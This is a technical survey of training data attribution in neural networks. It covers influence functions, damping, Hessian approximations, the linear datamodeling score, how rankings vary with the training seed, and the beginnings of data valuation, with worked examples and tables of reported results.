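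In linear regression, the estimated shift in the coefficients is the true shift multiplied by $1-h$, where $h$ is the case's leverage, a measure of how unusual its predictor values are. The estimate therefore falls further short for cases with higher leverage, which can reverse their ranking. For example, two cases with true effects of 2.0 and 1.7 and leverages of 0.5 and 0.1, respectively, would get estimates of 1.0 and 1.53.

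### Shortcuts in large networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. The original approach computes only the product of the inverse with the test gradient, by repeating the step

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha(H+\lambda I)v_k+\alpha\,g(z_{\text{test}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\lambda$ is the damping. With a small enough step size, $v_k$ approaches $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(z_{\text{test}})$. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that this may take thousands of steps, which makes it tempting to stop early. They show that stopping after $J$ steps has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. For example, 100 steps of size 0.01 act like an extra damping of 1.

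Damping can change which example ranks first. The earlier examples P and Q have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2), the test gradient is (1, 1), and the curvatures are 4 and 1. With damping $\lambda$, P scores $3/(4+\lambda)$ and Q scores $2/(1+\lambda)$, so Q ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 5 and P ranks first when it is above 5.

Stopping the solver early can have the same effect. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, it ranks P first after three steps but Q first when it finishes. Because the solver repeats the same arithmetic as training, its scores after three steps exactly equal the effects of three steps of gradient descent in the earlier table, even though they look like rough estimates of the effects of full retraining.

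Another shortcut is to calculate influence for the last layer alone and treat the rest of the network as a fixed way of describing the input. This makes the Hessian much smaller, but it leaves out any effect a training example had on the earlier layers.

### Accuracy in deeper and wider networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how accurate the estimates are in neural networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers in three species, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the original parameters, and compared the true and estimated changes in the loss on one test flower.

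For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse and needed damping, and the parameters moved very differently from what the formula predicted. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, with a considerable drop at eight layers. Replacing the exact Hessian with the iterative estimate made only a marginal difference, so on Iris most of the error came from the assumptions in the derivation rather than from the solver.

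They then tested image classifiers. For each classifier, they used two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they compared the estimated and measured effects of the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, listed roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

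| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 40 items have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so many of the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. The overall decline with depth is harder to attribute to chance. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, training without it raised the correlation for the highest-loss image in three of the five networks. In ResNet18, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

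The choice of test image mattered as much as the network. In a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST, correlations for the top training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Correlations were much lower for training images with middling scores, but this matters less to a user who sees only the top of the list. However, testing only the images a method ranks highest can't show whether it missed others with larger effects.

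On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the reference was as doubtful as the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes on all the images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

### Whether the validation was at fault

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues argued that the tests may have produced the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found that neither depth nor width significantly affected the correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

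This conclusion is weakened because, unlike in the original experiment, they retrained only the last layer after removing a flower and calculated influence for that layer alone. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem however deep the network is, so the test would probably miss the effect of depth even if it were real.

On larger datasets, Epifano and colleagues largely agreed with Basu and colleagues. The estimates were accurate for a small fully connected network on MNIST, but accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Epifano and colleagues blamed two parts of the procedure, one of which was the Spearman correlation. They showed that it could be about 0.85 both when the estimated effects matched the true ones apart from scale and when the two differed widely. This matters to someone who wants to know how much a prediction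 would change, but less for an explanation that only lists the top examples.

The other was continuing from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly after a removal. On MNIST it fluctuated, which suggested that the model had left its original minimum and that the measured change was therefore no longer the effect of the missing image. Basu and colleagues had compared the two ways of retraining and found similar correlations, so the evidence conflicts.

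Epifano and colleagues also suggested that a first-order estimate may be too coarse for the small effect of removing one example from a large dataset. Removing one flower from Iris changes the weights by about 0.007, and removing one image from MNIST changes them by about 0.00002. But a first-order estimate usually improves as the change gets smaller. The more serious difficulty is that the true effect becomes too small to distinguish from the noise of retraining.

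They concluded that flawed tests are no reason to call influence functions inaccurate. By the same reasoning, high correlations from those tests are little reason to call the functions accurate.

### What damped influence functions approximate

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five sources: starting from trained parameters, damping, stopping before convergence, treating the network as linear, and solving for the inverse inexactly. They argued that influence functions in neural networks are a poor guide to leave-one-out retraining but a good approximation to the proximal Bregman response function.

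Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training actually stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The response function describes the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term replaces the training loss. If $y_i$ and $y_i^s$ are the outputs of the new and the current model on example $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss as a function of those outputs, then

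$$D_i=\ell_i(y_i)-\ell_i(y_i^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)^\top(y_i-y_i^s).$$

This quantity, a Bregman divergence, is zero when the outputs have not moved and grows as they move away. The objective therefore doesn't reward fitting the training labels better. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$, minimizing it favors a model that fits $z$ worse but keeps its outputs on the training data near their current values and its parameters near $\theta^s$.

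For a small $\varepsilon$, treat the outputs as linear in the parameters. The first term becomes $\frac12(\theta-\theta^s)^\top G(\theta-\theta^s)$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\theta-\theta^s\approx-\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g(z).$$

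This is the shift given by the influence function with $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$, which most large-scale methods calculate. The derivation doesn't require a convex loss or a converged model, because the first term is minimized at $\theta^s$ by construction. Damping also becomes part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, rather than a source of error in the estimate.

Influence functions are then more accurate than the retraining tests suggested, but someone who wants to know what would happen if a photograph had never been in the training set still lacks an accurate answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes that make the Hessian invertible move the target away from the leave-one-out effect.

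### Better approximations of the Hessian

Later work mostly stopped testing against single removals and usually uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead. Researchers train models on random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set, and record the output on a test case. The attribution method being tested predicts the output for each subset by adding up its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets. Removing many examples at once changes the output more than removing one, so random variation in training matters less.

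Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, used the LDS to test whether a more faithful Hessian gives better influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting, and introduced the usual shortcuts one at a time:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix.
2. Treat each layer as independent of the others.
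3. Build each layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, with a correction for scale (EK-FAC).
4. Leave out the correction (K-FAC).

Each added shortcut generally lowered the LDS, although the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix scored similarly. The gaps narrowed as training approached convergence and widened with depth. The shortcuts that distorted the matrix most did not always lower the LDS most. The table shows how much each of the four steps contributed to the total matrix error and the total loss of LDS in an eight-layer network.

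| Shortcut | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Independent layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs (passes over the data), the Gauss–Newton step added only 4% of the matrix error but accounted for 72% of the lost LDS. A method can therefore approximate the Hessian much better overall without predicting the results of retraining much better. These findings come from very small networks and one dataset, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

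Wang, Nguyen and colleagues improved the calculation for larger models. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to guide the iterative solver, which usually converges in fewer than 200 steps. They tested it on tabular data, images and GPT-2, a small language model, using 100 subsets that each contained half the training data. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 after averaging scores across models trained with different seeds. It improved most on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

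To find the source of the gain, they also kept only the directions in which the loss curves steeply, and the LDS fell. Iterative solvers are slowest to get the directions of low curvature right, and damping suppresses those directions first. Q acts along a direction of lower curvature than P, so it loses its lead when damping is high.

### Choosing the damping

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that the best damping is not zero, even though low-curvature directions matter so much. They varied the settings of several methods, including three ways of calculating influence functions, TracIn, and two methods that compress gradients before comparing them, TRAK and LoGra. They used a simple network on MNIST, a convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and calculated each LDS from 50 retrained models.

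For influence functions with one common solver, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Scoring after five epochs gave the best result on MNIST but a poor one on the CIFAR-10 task. For TRAK, keeping more of the gradient lowered the LDS when damping was low and raised it when damping was well chosen. Comparing two methods at their default settings may therefore show little more than which defaults suit the dataset better.

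Searching for the best damping normally requires retraining many models, which is the expense that influence methods are meant to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed a rule that needs only the trained model. Let $u$ be the gradient of the test output and $F$ the average outer product of the training gradients, which stands in for the Hessian. For $k=1,2,3$, define

$$t_k=u^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,u,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}.$$

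The rule is to calculate $\xi$ for several values of $\lambda$, average it over some test cases, and pick the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the damping is so large that differences in curvature no longer matter, and it can be near 0 when the damping is so small that a few nearly flat directions dominate. The 0.5 target comes from experiment, and 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well.

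In tests across six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a model of piano music, the rule generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. Placing the damping at a fixed point in the range of eigenvalues of $F$ worked in some settings but not others.

These results complicate the idea that approximation error hides the correct ranking. Wang, Deng and colleagues also proved that the LDS typically rises as damping increases from zero, under technical assumptions and for a version of the score that uses ordinary correlation. The undamped formula therefore typically predicts retraining less well than one with some damping. This is probably because dividing by a curvature close to zero magnifies any error in the gradient. Some damping reduces this problem, but too much discards useful information. The result applies to $F$, which is itself a substitute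 for the Hessian. Still, researchers who tune damping to raise the LDS are choosing the ranking that scores best on a benchmark, and they would not arrive at it by computing the original formula more exactly.

### Differentiating through one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided the Hessian. They fixed the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same model. The model's output then depends only on the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of the training examples, and one can ask how it changes with each weight.

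Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, that is, the parameters and whatever the optimiser stores. Each step computes $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, and the output $f(w)$ depends on the last state $s_T$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w_i}.$$

The algorithm starts from the finished model and works backwards. At each step it recovers the saved state and the batch of data, calculates how the example weights affected that update, and multiplies this by the effect of the update on the final output. The sum of these products over all steps is the exact influence function for that training run. The method doesn't require convexity, convergence or damping. For P and Q with a step size of 0.1, it would give the values in the earlier table for the number of steps trained.

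The method still assumes that changes are small, because it uses a rate of change to predict the effect of removing data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of a convolutional network's CIFAR-10 training data, the method's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, its LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Removing more data, up to 20%, made the predictions less accurate.

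Part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 arises because the existing methods estimate how models would behave on average over random training runs, while the test compared their estimates with retraining in which all the randomness was fixed. Even a perfect estimate of the average would miss whatever is peculiar to one run. The 0.96 is therefore strong evidence that an accurate ranking exists for a given run, but the gap overstates how poorly the existing methods estimate the average.

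For each test case, the method needs about three to five times as much compute as training the model, so explaining 100 predictions would take as much as several hundred training runs. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which many standard training procedures don't do. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to data used in those steps.

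### Whether better estimates agree on the top examples

The main results of Hong and colleagues, of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, and of Ilyas and Engstrom are LDS values. A higher LDS means that a method's predictions are closer to the results of retraining, but it doesn't by itself show that two improved methods would list the same examples.

How much agreement it guarantees follows from a property of correlations. If two sets of predictions correlate with the same outcomes at $r_1$ and $r_2$, the correlation between them is at least

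$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

Two methods with an LDS of 0.6 on the same test case could have predictions that correlate at anything from −0.28 to 1. At an LDS of 0.96, the lower limit is 0.84. These limits also apply to the scores for individual examples, because the linear correlation between two methods' summed scores over all subsets of a fixed size equals the linear correlation between their individual scores. Two methods with an LDS of 0.6 can therefore disagree almost completely, which an LDS of 0.96 rules out. Even at 0.96, their highest-ranked examples could differ, because a high overall correlation guarantees little about the top of the ranking.

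Sindlinger and colleagues ran a closer test by comparing three versions of the influence function on the same language models. The versions differed only in how they treated curvature. One ignored it, another, TrackStar, estimated it from compressed gradients, and the third used K-FAC. All three scaled the gradients to equal length. The researchers trained a second model after removing training sentences with a certain grammatical feature, such as "himself" referring back to a boy. They then took test sentences that only the full model handled correctly and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences contained the feature. They did the same with facts, such as which country a city belongs to.

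K-FAC did best on all four grammatical features and TrackStar did best on facts. The version without curvature was consistently the weakest. In the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right feature for constructions such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for words like "himself", where a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the highest figure was 35%.

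In theory, K-FAC approximates the Hessian most closely of the three methods, so its worse performance on facts seems to count against the view that closer approximations lead to the correct list. But the test scores sentences by whether they look relevant, and the model may have learned from sentences that don't. For the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The sentences with one name might be mistakes, or they might have shaped the answer, which could be tested by removing them and retraining the model.

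Methods are certain to agree only if they solve the same equation. ASTRA and the plain iterative solver, given the same model, output and damping, must reach the same ranking if they run long enough. MAGIC calculates a different quantity, the derivative through an actual training run. Its results would match ASTRA's for a convex model trained to its minimum and scored without damping, but for a network that stops training after a few epochs, the two methods can give different rankings without either being wrong. A direct test would compare their top-ten lists for the same predictions of one trained network.

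## The view that random training leaves no single correct ranking

MAGIC can compute an accurate ranking for one training run, but another seed may give a different model and a different ranking. Leave-one-out influence is therefore also random. If a developer retrains twice without the same photograph, the loss on a test case changes by two different amounts, and the difference between them can exceed the photograph's average effect. On this view, retraining without each example in turn would not reveal a single correct ranking, because a second round of retraining would produce a different one.

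Random training undermines the usual way of settling a disagreement between two methods, which is to compare each with the leave-one-out ranking. If that ranking changes with the seed, a method that matches it on one seed may not match it on another. But random training can't explain why two methods disagree about one trained model, because both work from the same parameters.

### How many runs it takes to tell two examples apart

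Let $f(D,\xi)$ be the loss on a test case after training on dataset $D$ with seed $\xi$. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues call the average effect of removing $z$ the expected leave-one-out score:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[f(D\setminus z,\xi)-f(D,\xi)\right].$$

Suppose the test loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.05$ across seeds. Removing example A raises the average loss by 0.010, and removing example B raises it by 0.005, a difference of $\delta=0.005$. If we train one model without A and one without B, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.071, so A appears more influential only about 53% of the time.

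With $R$ runs for each example, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. For $\delta$ to be twice the standard error, which puts the two examples in the right order about 98% of the time, we need

$$R=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=800$$

runs without A and another 800 without B. Halving the gap between the examples would quadruple both numbers.

Using the same seeds for both examples can reduce the number of runs required. If the losses of two runs with the same seed have a correlation of $r$, that number is multiplied by $1-r$, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 80. This only helps if removing one example leaves the rest of the run much the same.

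### Agreement between seeds

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how well influence scores agree when only the randomness of training changes. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 1 on 1,000 MNIST images, and A from B on about 800 images from CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with each of four seeds and compared all six pairs of runs. They varied the initial weights, the data order and the batch size separately. The table gives average Spearman correlations on MNIST. Its last column gives the overlap between the top tenths of the rankings when the initial weights changed, which would be 10% by chance.

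| Method | Initial weights | Data order | Batch size | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.116 | 18.8% |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 26.1% |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 55.8% |
| Representer points | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 62.5% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.704 | 59.1% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.867 | 0.956 | 0.951 | 55.4% |

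Representer point selection multiplies the similarity of two examples' last-layer features by a measure of the model's error on the training example.

Leave-one-out retraining, supposedly the standard for judging the other methods, was almost as unstable as the influence function. On CoMNIST, its correlation across initial weights was 0.004, and the top tenths of its rankings overlapped by 11.6%, barely more than chance. The scores varied this much even though the full and retrained models started from the same weights within each seed. However, these classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, and removing one image from such an easy task probably has a tiny effect, so the noise is relatively large.

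The top tenths of the influence function's rankings overlapped by 26%, even though the full rankings were almost unrelated. This may be because the same atypical images have large gradients in every run, which puts them at one end of the ranking or the other, depending on the seed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the damped Hessian exactly, so an inaccurate solver can't explain the disagreement between rankings.

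### Stable scores that may still be wrong

Stability doesn't make a ranking correct. Pixel similarity gives the same ranking for every seed because it ignores the model altogether.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard also tested whether the methods could find poisoned data. In the MNIST version, they added a small trigger to 100 training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the network learned to associate the trigger with the label 1. For a test image with the trigger, the poisoned training images should get the highest scores. They state that the three most stable methods, representer points and the two gradient scores, performed worst on this test.

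Their detailed results only partly support this. With averaging over 20 models, all the methods found the poisoned images on MNIST. On CoMNIST, gradient cosine succeeded, but representer points and the gradient dot product failed, as did the influence function, one of the least stable methods. In this experiment, a method's stability did not reliably predict whether it succeeded.

A method can also be more stable than the quantity it estimates. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that gradient cosine gave consistent scores on images whose leave-one-out effects varied widely between seeds. They call such estimates overconfident and warn practitioners against trusting them.

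### Similar examples that can replace each other

Leave-one-out scores can mislead even when training involves no randomness. Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this with a classifier that has two similar training points on each side of its boundary. Removing either point of a pair barely moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. Each point therefore gets a low leave-one-out score, although the two together determine some of the predictions.

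Suppose the loss on a test case is 0.1 when the training data contain at least one of two particular points and 1.0 when they contain neither. Each point then has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but removing both raises the loss by 0.9. If we instead average the effect of removing one point over random halves of the data, the other point is missing about half the time, so each scores about 0.45. *TRAK* (2023) relates its scores to a similar average over random subsets of the training data.

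A third way is to credit each example with the fall in test loss that follows its own update during training. This is the original, idealised form of TracIn. Its credit depends on the data order, because whichever point of the pair comes first in training gets most of the credit and leaves little loss for the second to remove. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, changing the order gave this version a Spearman correlation of only 0.432, compared with 0.954 for TracIn at checkpoints.

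In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they swapped the first two images of the digit 1 in an MNIST training set and changed nothing else. The same image scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later.

### Treating influence as a distribution

If influence varies between runs, researchers can report its whole distribution. Nguyen and colleagues did this for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets, one with 150 training images of three MNIST digits and one with 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a two-layer convolutional network from 10 starting points, with and without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. For each pair, they tested whether the average of the 50 measured effects differed from zero.

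The p-values for leave-one-out averaged 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so the CIFAR-10 figure is too high to take literally. The average effect comes from comparing runs that share a starting point, but the estimate of its uncertainty comes from comparing every run with every other, which probably exaggerates the noise. The p-values are more useful for comparing settings.

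By this comparison, the initial weights mattered more than the composition of the batches. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the initial weights and varied only the batches, the averages fell to 0.025 on MNIST and 0.487 on CIFAR-10. A larger model, a vision transformer fine-tuned on the same MNIST images, was much noisier, with an average of 0.786 when only the batches varied.

In every experiment with convolutional networks, some pairs had a clear effect, but they were usually a minority, and the transformer had practically none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for pairs with a clear effect. Even for these pairs, the approximate methods' averaged scores correlated only weakly with leave-one-out and much more strongly with one another. Noise therefore accounts for only part of the gap between these methods and retraining. The rest fits the view that they measure something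 different, the effect of a small change to the finished model.

Once influence is a distribution, ranking examples requires a way to summarise it. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second has a 10% chance of raising it by 1 point and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first, because removing the second would probably achieve nothing, but one who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model will get the larger gain.

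Panda and colleagues nevertheless propose a single ranking. They score each example by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether the data had included it. They argue that when training has many similar steps, one number determines this, roughly the shift the example causes divided by the random spread. Their algorithm estimates the number from a single run by using variation between training steps in place of variation between runs. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, their scores varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of a method that averages gradient similarities. But developers don't always care about the effects that are easy to detect, so this ranking also depends on which question is asked.

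### Changes in the spread of outputs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the difference between two distributions of a model output, one for training with the example and one for training without it. The difference can be the change in mean, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other. For two equal-sized samples of a single number, the Wasserstein distance is the root mean square of the differences between the sorted values, paired in order.

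Here is an invented example with four training runs, where the output is the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

| | All data | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Change in mean | – | −0.10 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | – | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A is influential and B has no influence when influence is measured by the change in the mean. B ranks higher under the Wasserstein distance because removing it makes the model's confidence depend heavily on the seed.

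Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models to check whether such differences occur in real data. They ranked random subsets of the training data, rather than single examples, by the effect of removing them. For a network that predicts concrete strength, the top tenth by change in mean output shared 47% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% with the top tenth by change in variance. For an MNIST network, the figures were 54% and 11%. Chance overlap is 10%, so the subsets that most affect the average output were practically unrelated to those that most affect its variance. Even unlimited retraining would not remove this disagreement.

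### Influence functions without convexity

The classical derivation of the influence function requires a loss with a single lowest point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach the same formula by following a training run. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps move as we reduce the weight of example $z$ in the training loss. Differentiating the update rule of gradient descent, and averaging over the random batches, gives

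$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta\left(H_t\,r_t-g_t(z)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $H_t$ and $g_t(z)$ are the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ at the current parameters. Once the parameters settle, $r_t$ stops changing when $H\,r=g(z)$. If $H$ has an inverse, this means that

$$r=H^{-1}g(z).$$

Multiplying by $1/n$ gives the usual estimate of how the parameters would move if $z$ were absent.

The argument allows the loss to have many minima, because it concerns only the one that this run reached. Another seed may lead to another minimum, with its own Hessian and ranking. If we train many models and shift each by its own influence function, the shifted models approximate the distribution we would get by retraining without $z$.

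The proof still has demanding conditions. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, the run must converge to a minimum, and the gradient of $z$ must have no component along directions in which the loss is flat. In the concrete-strength task, the influence function's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the whole run, but only late in training. The result therefore offers little support for influence functions in networks whose training stops early.

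### What averaging over seeds stabilises, and its cost

The simplest remedy for noise is to average scores over several seeds. Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged each method's scores over 20 models, repeated this with 20 new models and compared the two averages. These are the MNIST results, alongside those for pairs of single models.

| Method | Spearman, single | Spearman, averaged | Top-10% overlap, single | Top-10% overlap, averaged |
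|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.050 | 0.130 | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| Influence function | 0.035 | −0.004 | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.746 | 0.936 | 62.4% | 81.7% |
| Representer points | 0.935 | 0.995 | 67.5% | 93.5% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.604 | 0.749 | 57.8% | 87.3% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.896 | 0.991 | 62.2% | 89.4% |

Averaging helped most of the methods that were already fairly stable. It did little for leave-one-out and nothing for the influence function. On CoMNIST, the averaged leave-one-out rankings were still unrelated to each other.

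Twenty runs may be too few. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". In the concrete-strength task, they predicted the effect of removing each training example by differentiating through training. The correlation with actual retraining was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. At least for this small network, the examples had a stable ranking by average effect, and an attribution method could find much of it.

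Measuring such averages takes a lot of computation even for a small language model. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences and tested the effect of removing 50 of them individually. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left one out, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Two gradient-based methods, with scores also averaged over the seeds, reached Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the averaged effects. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would take 51,250 runs.

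Noise affects the LDS too, even though each subset leaves out many examples at once. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define $\lambda$ as the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If a method's predictions have a linear correlation of $\rho$ with the true average outputs, their correlation with averages over $R$ seeds is

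$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They estimated a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect prediction of the averages would therefore score only about 0.48 when tested against one retrained model per subset, and about 0.77 when tested against five.

Single examples are far harder to rank than subsets. If each subset contains half of the $n$ training examples and the examples' effects are additive, the variance due to the choice of subset is $n/4$ times the variance of the individual effects. With 50,000 examples, a $\lambda$ of 3.43 for subsets would correspond to about 43,000 for single examples. The hundreds of seeds that were enough for the concrete data would then be far too few, unless runs with the same seed stayed very similar.

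Researchers have found ways to deal with the noise using less computation. Vary and colleagues estimate its variance from as few as two seeds per subset and correct the LDS for it, which reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. This gives a better estimate of a method's overall accuracy, but it doesn't identify the training example with the largest effect. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) proposes replacing independently trained models with variants of one model, made by randomly switching off units or by brief fine-tuning. These variants share a starting point, so they may miss much of the variation that comes from the initial weights.

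### The deployed model and the average model

Someone refused a loan by a model wants to know what affected that model's decision. An average over models the bank never used seems to answer a different question, and could even mislead. If two training examples can replace each other, the average gives them equal credit, although the deployed model may have learned mostly from the one it saw first. Ilyas and Engstrom raise this objection to averaging, which is why they attribute a single training run.

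But averages are useful to a developer who wants to delete harmful examples and retrain with a new seed. The developer needs to know which examples usually cause harm, because those that hurt only the old model may not hurt the next one. An explanation should therefore state whether it describes the deployed model or the training procedure. If it describes the procedure, it should also state how many runs it averages and how much the results varied between them.

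Even for the deployed model, fixing the seed doesn't fully determine what model training would produce without a given example. Removing the example can leave its batch one short, as in Li, Le and colleagues' experiment, or the next example can move up to fill the gap, which changes every later batch in that pass. Both approaches are reasonable, and they can lead to different models.

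## The view that the choice is arbitrary and can be exploited

Ranking examples involves many choices, such as which of two reasonable methods to use when retraining a model without a given example. A sceptical view is that even if different metrics answer different questions, saying what you want to know often leaves several equally defensible specifications. Someone who asks which examples contributed most to a classifier's performance hasn't said how to measure performance, and may have no reason to prefer one measure to another. The ranking then partly reflects the analyst's choice, and an analyst with a stake in the result can choose the ranking that suits them.

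This matters most in data valuation, which scores training examples by how much they are worth to a model. A developer may drop the lowest-scoring examples, or pay people according to the scores of the data they supplied.

### Marginal contributions and their weights

Most data valuation starts from a utility function $U(S)$, the score of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the data, such as its accuracy on a test set. The marginal contribution of example $i$ to $S$ is the change in that score when $i$ joins the subset. A semivalue is a weighted average of these contributions over all the subsets that leave $i$ out:

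$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}w_{|S|}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right].$$

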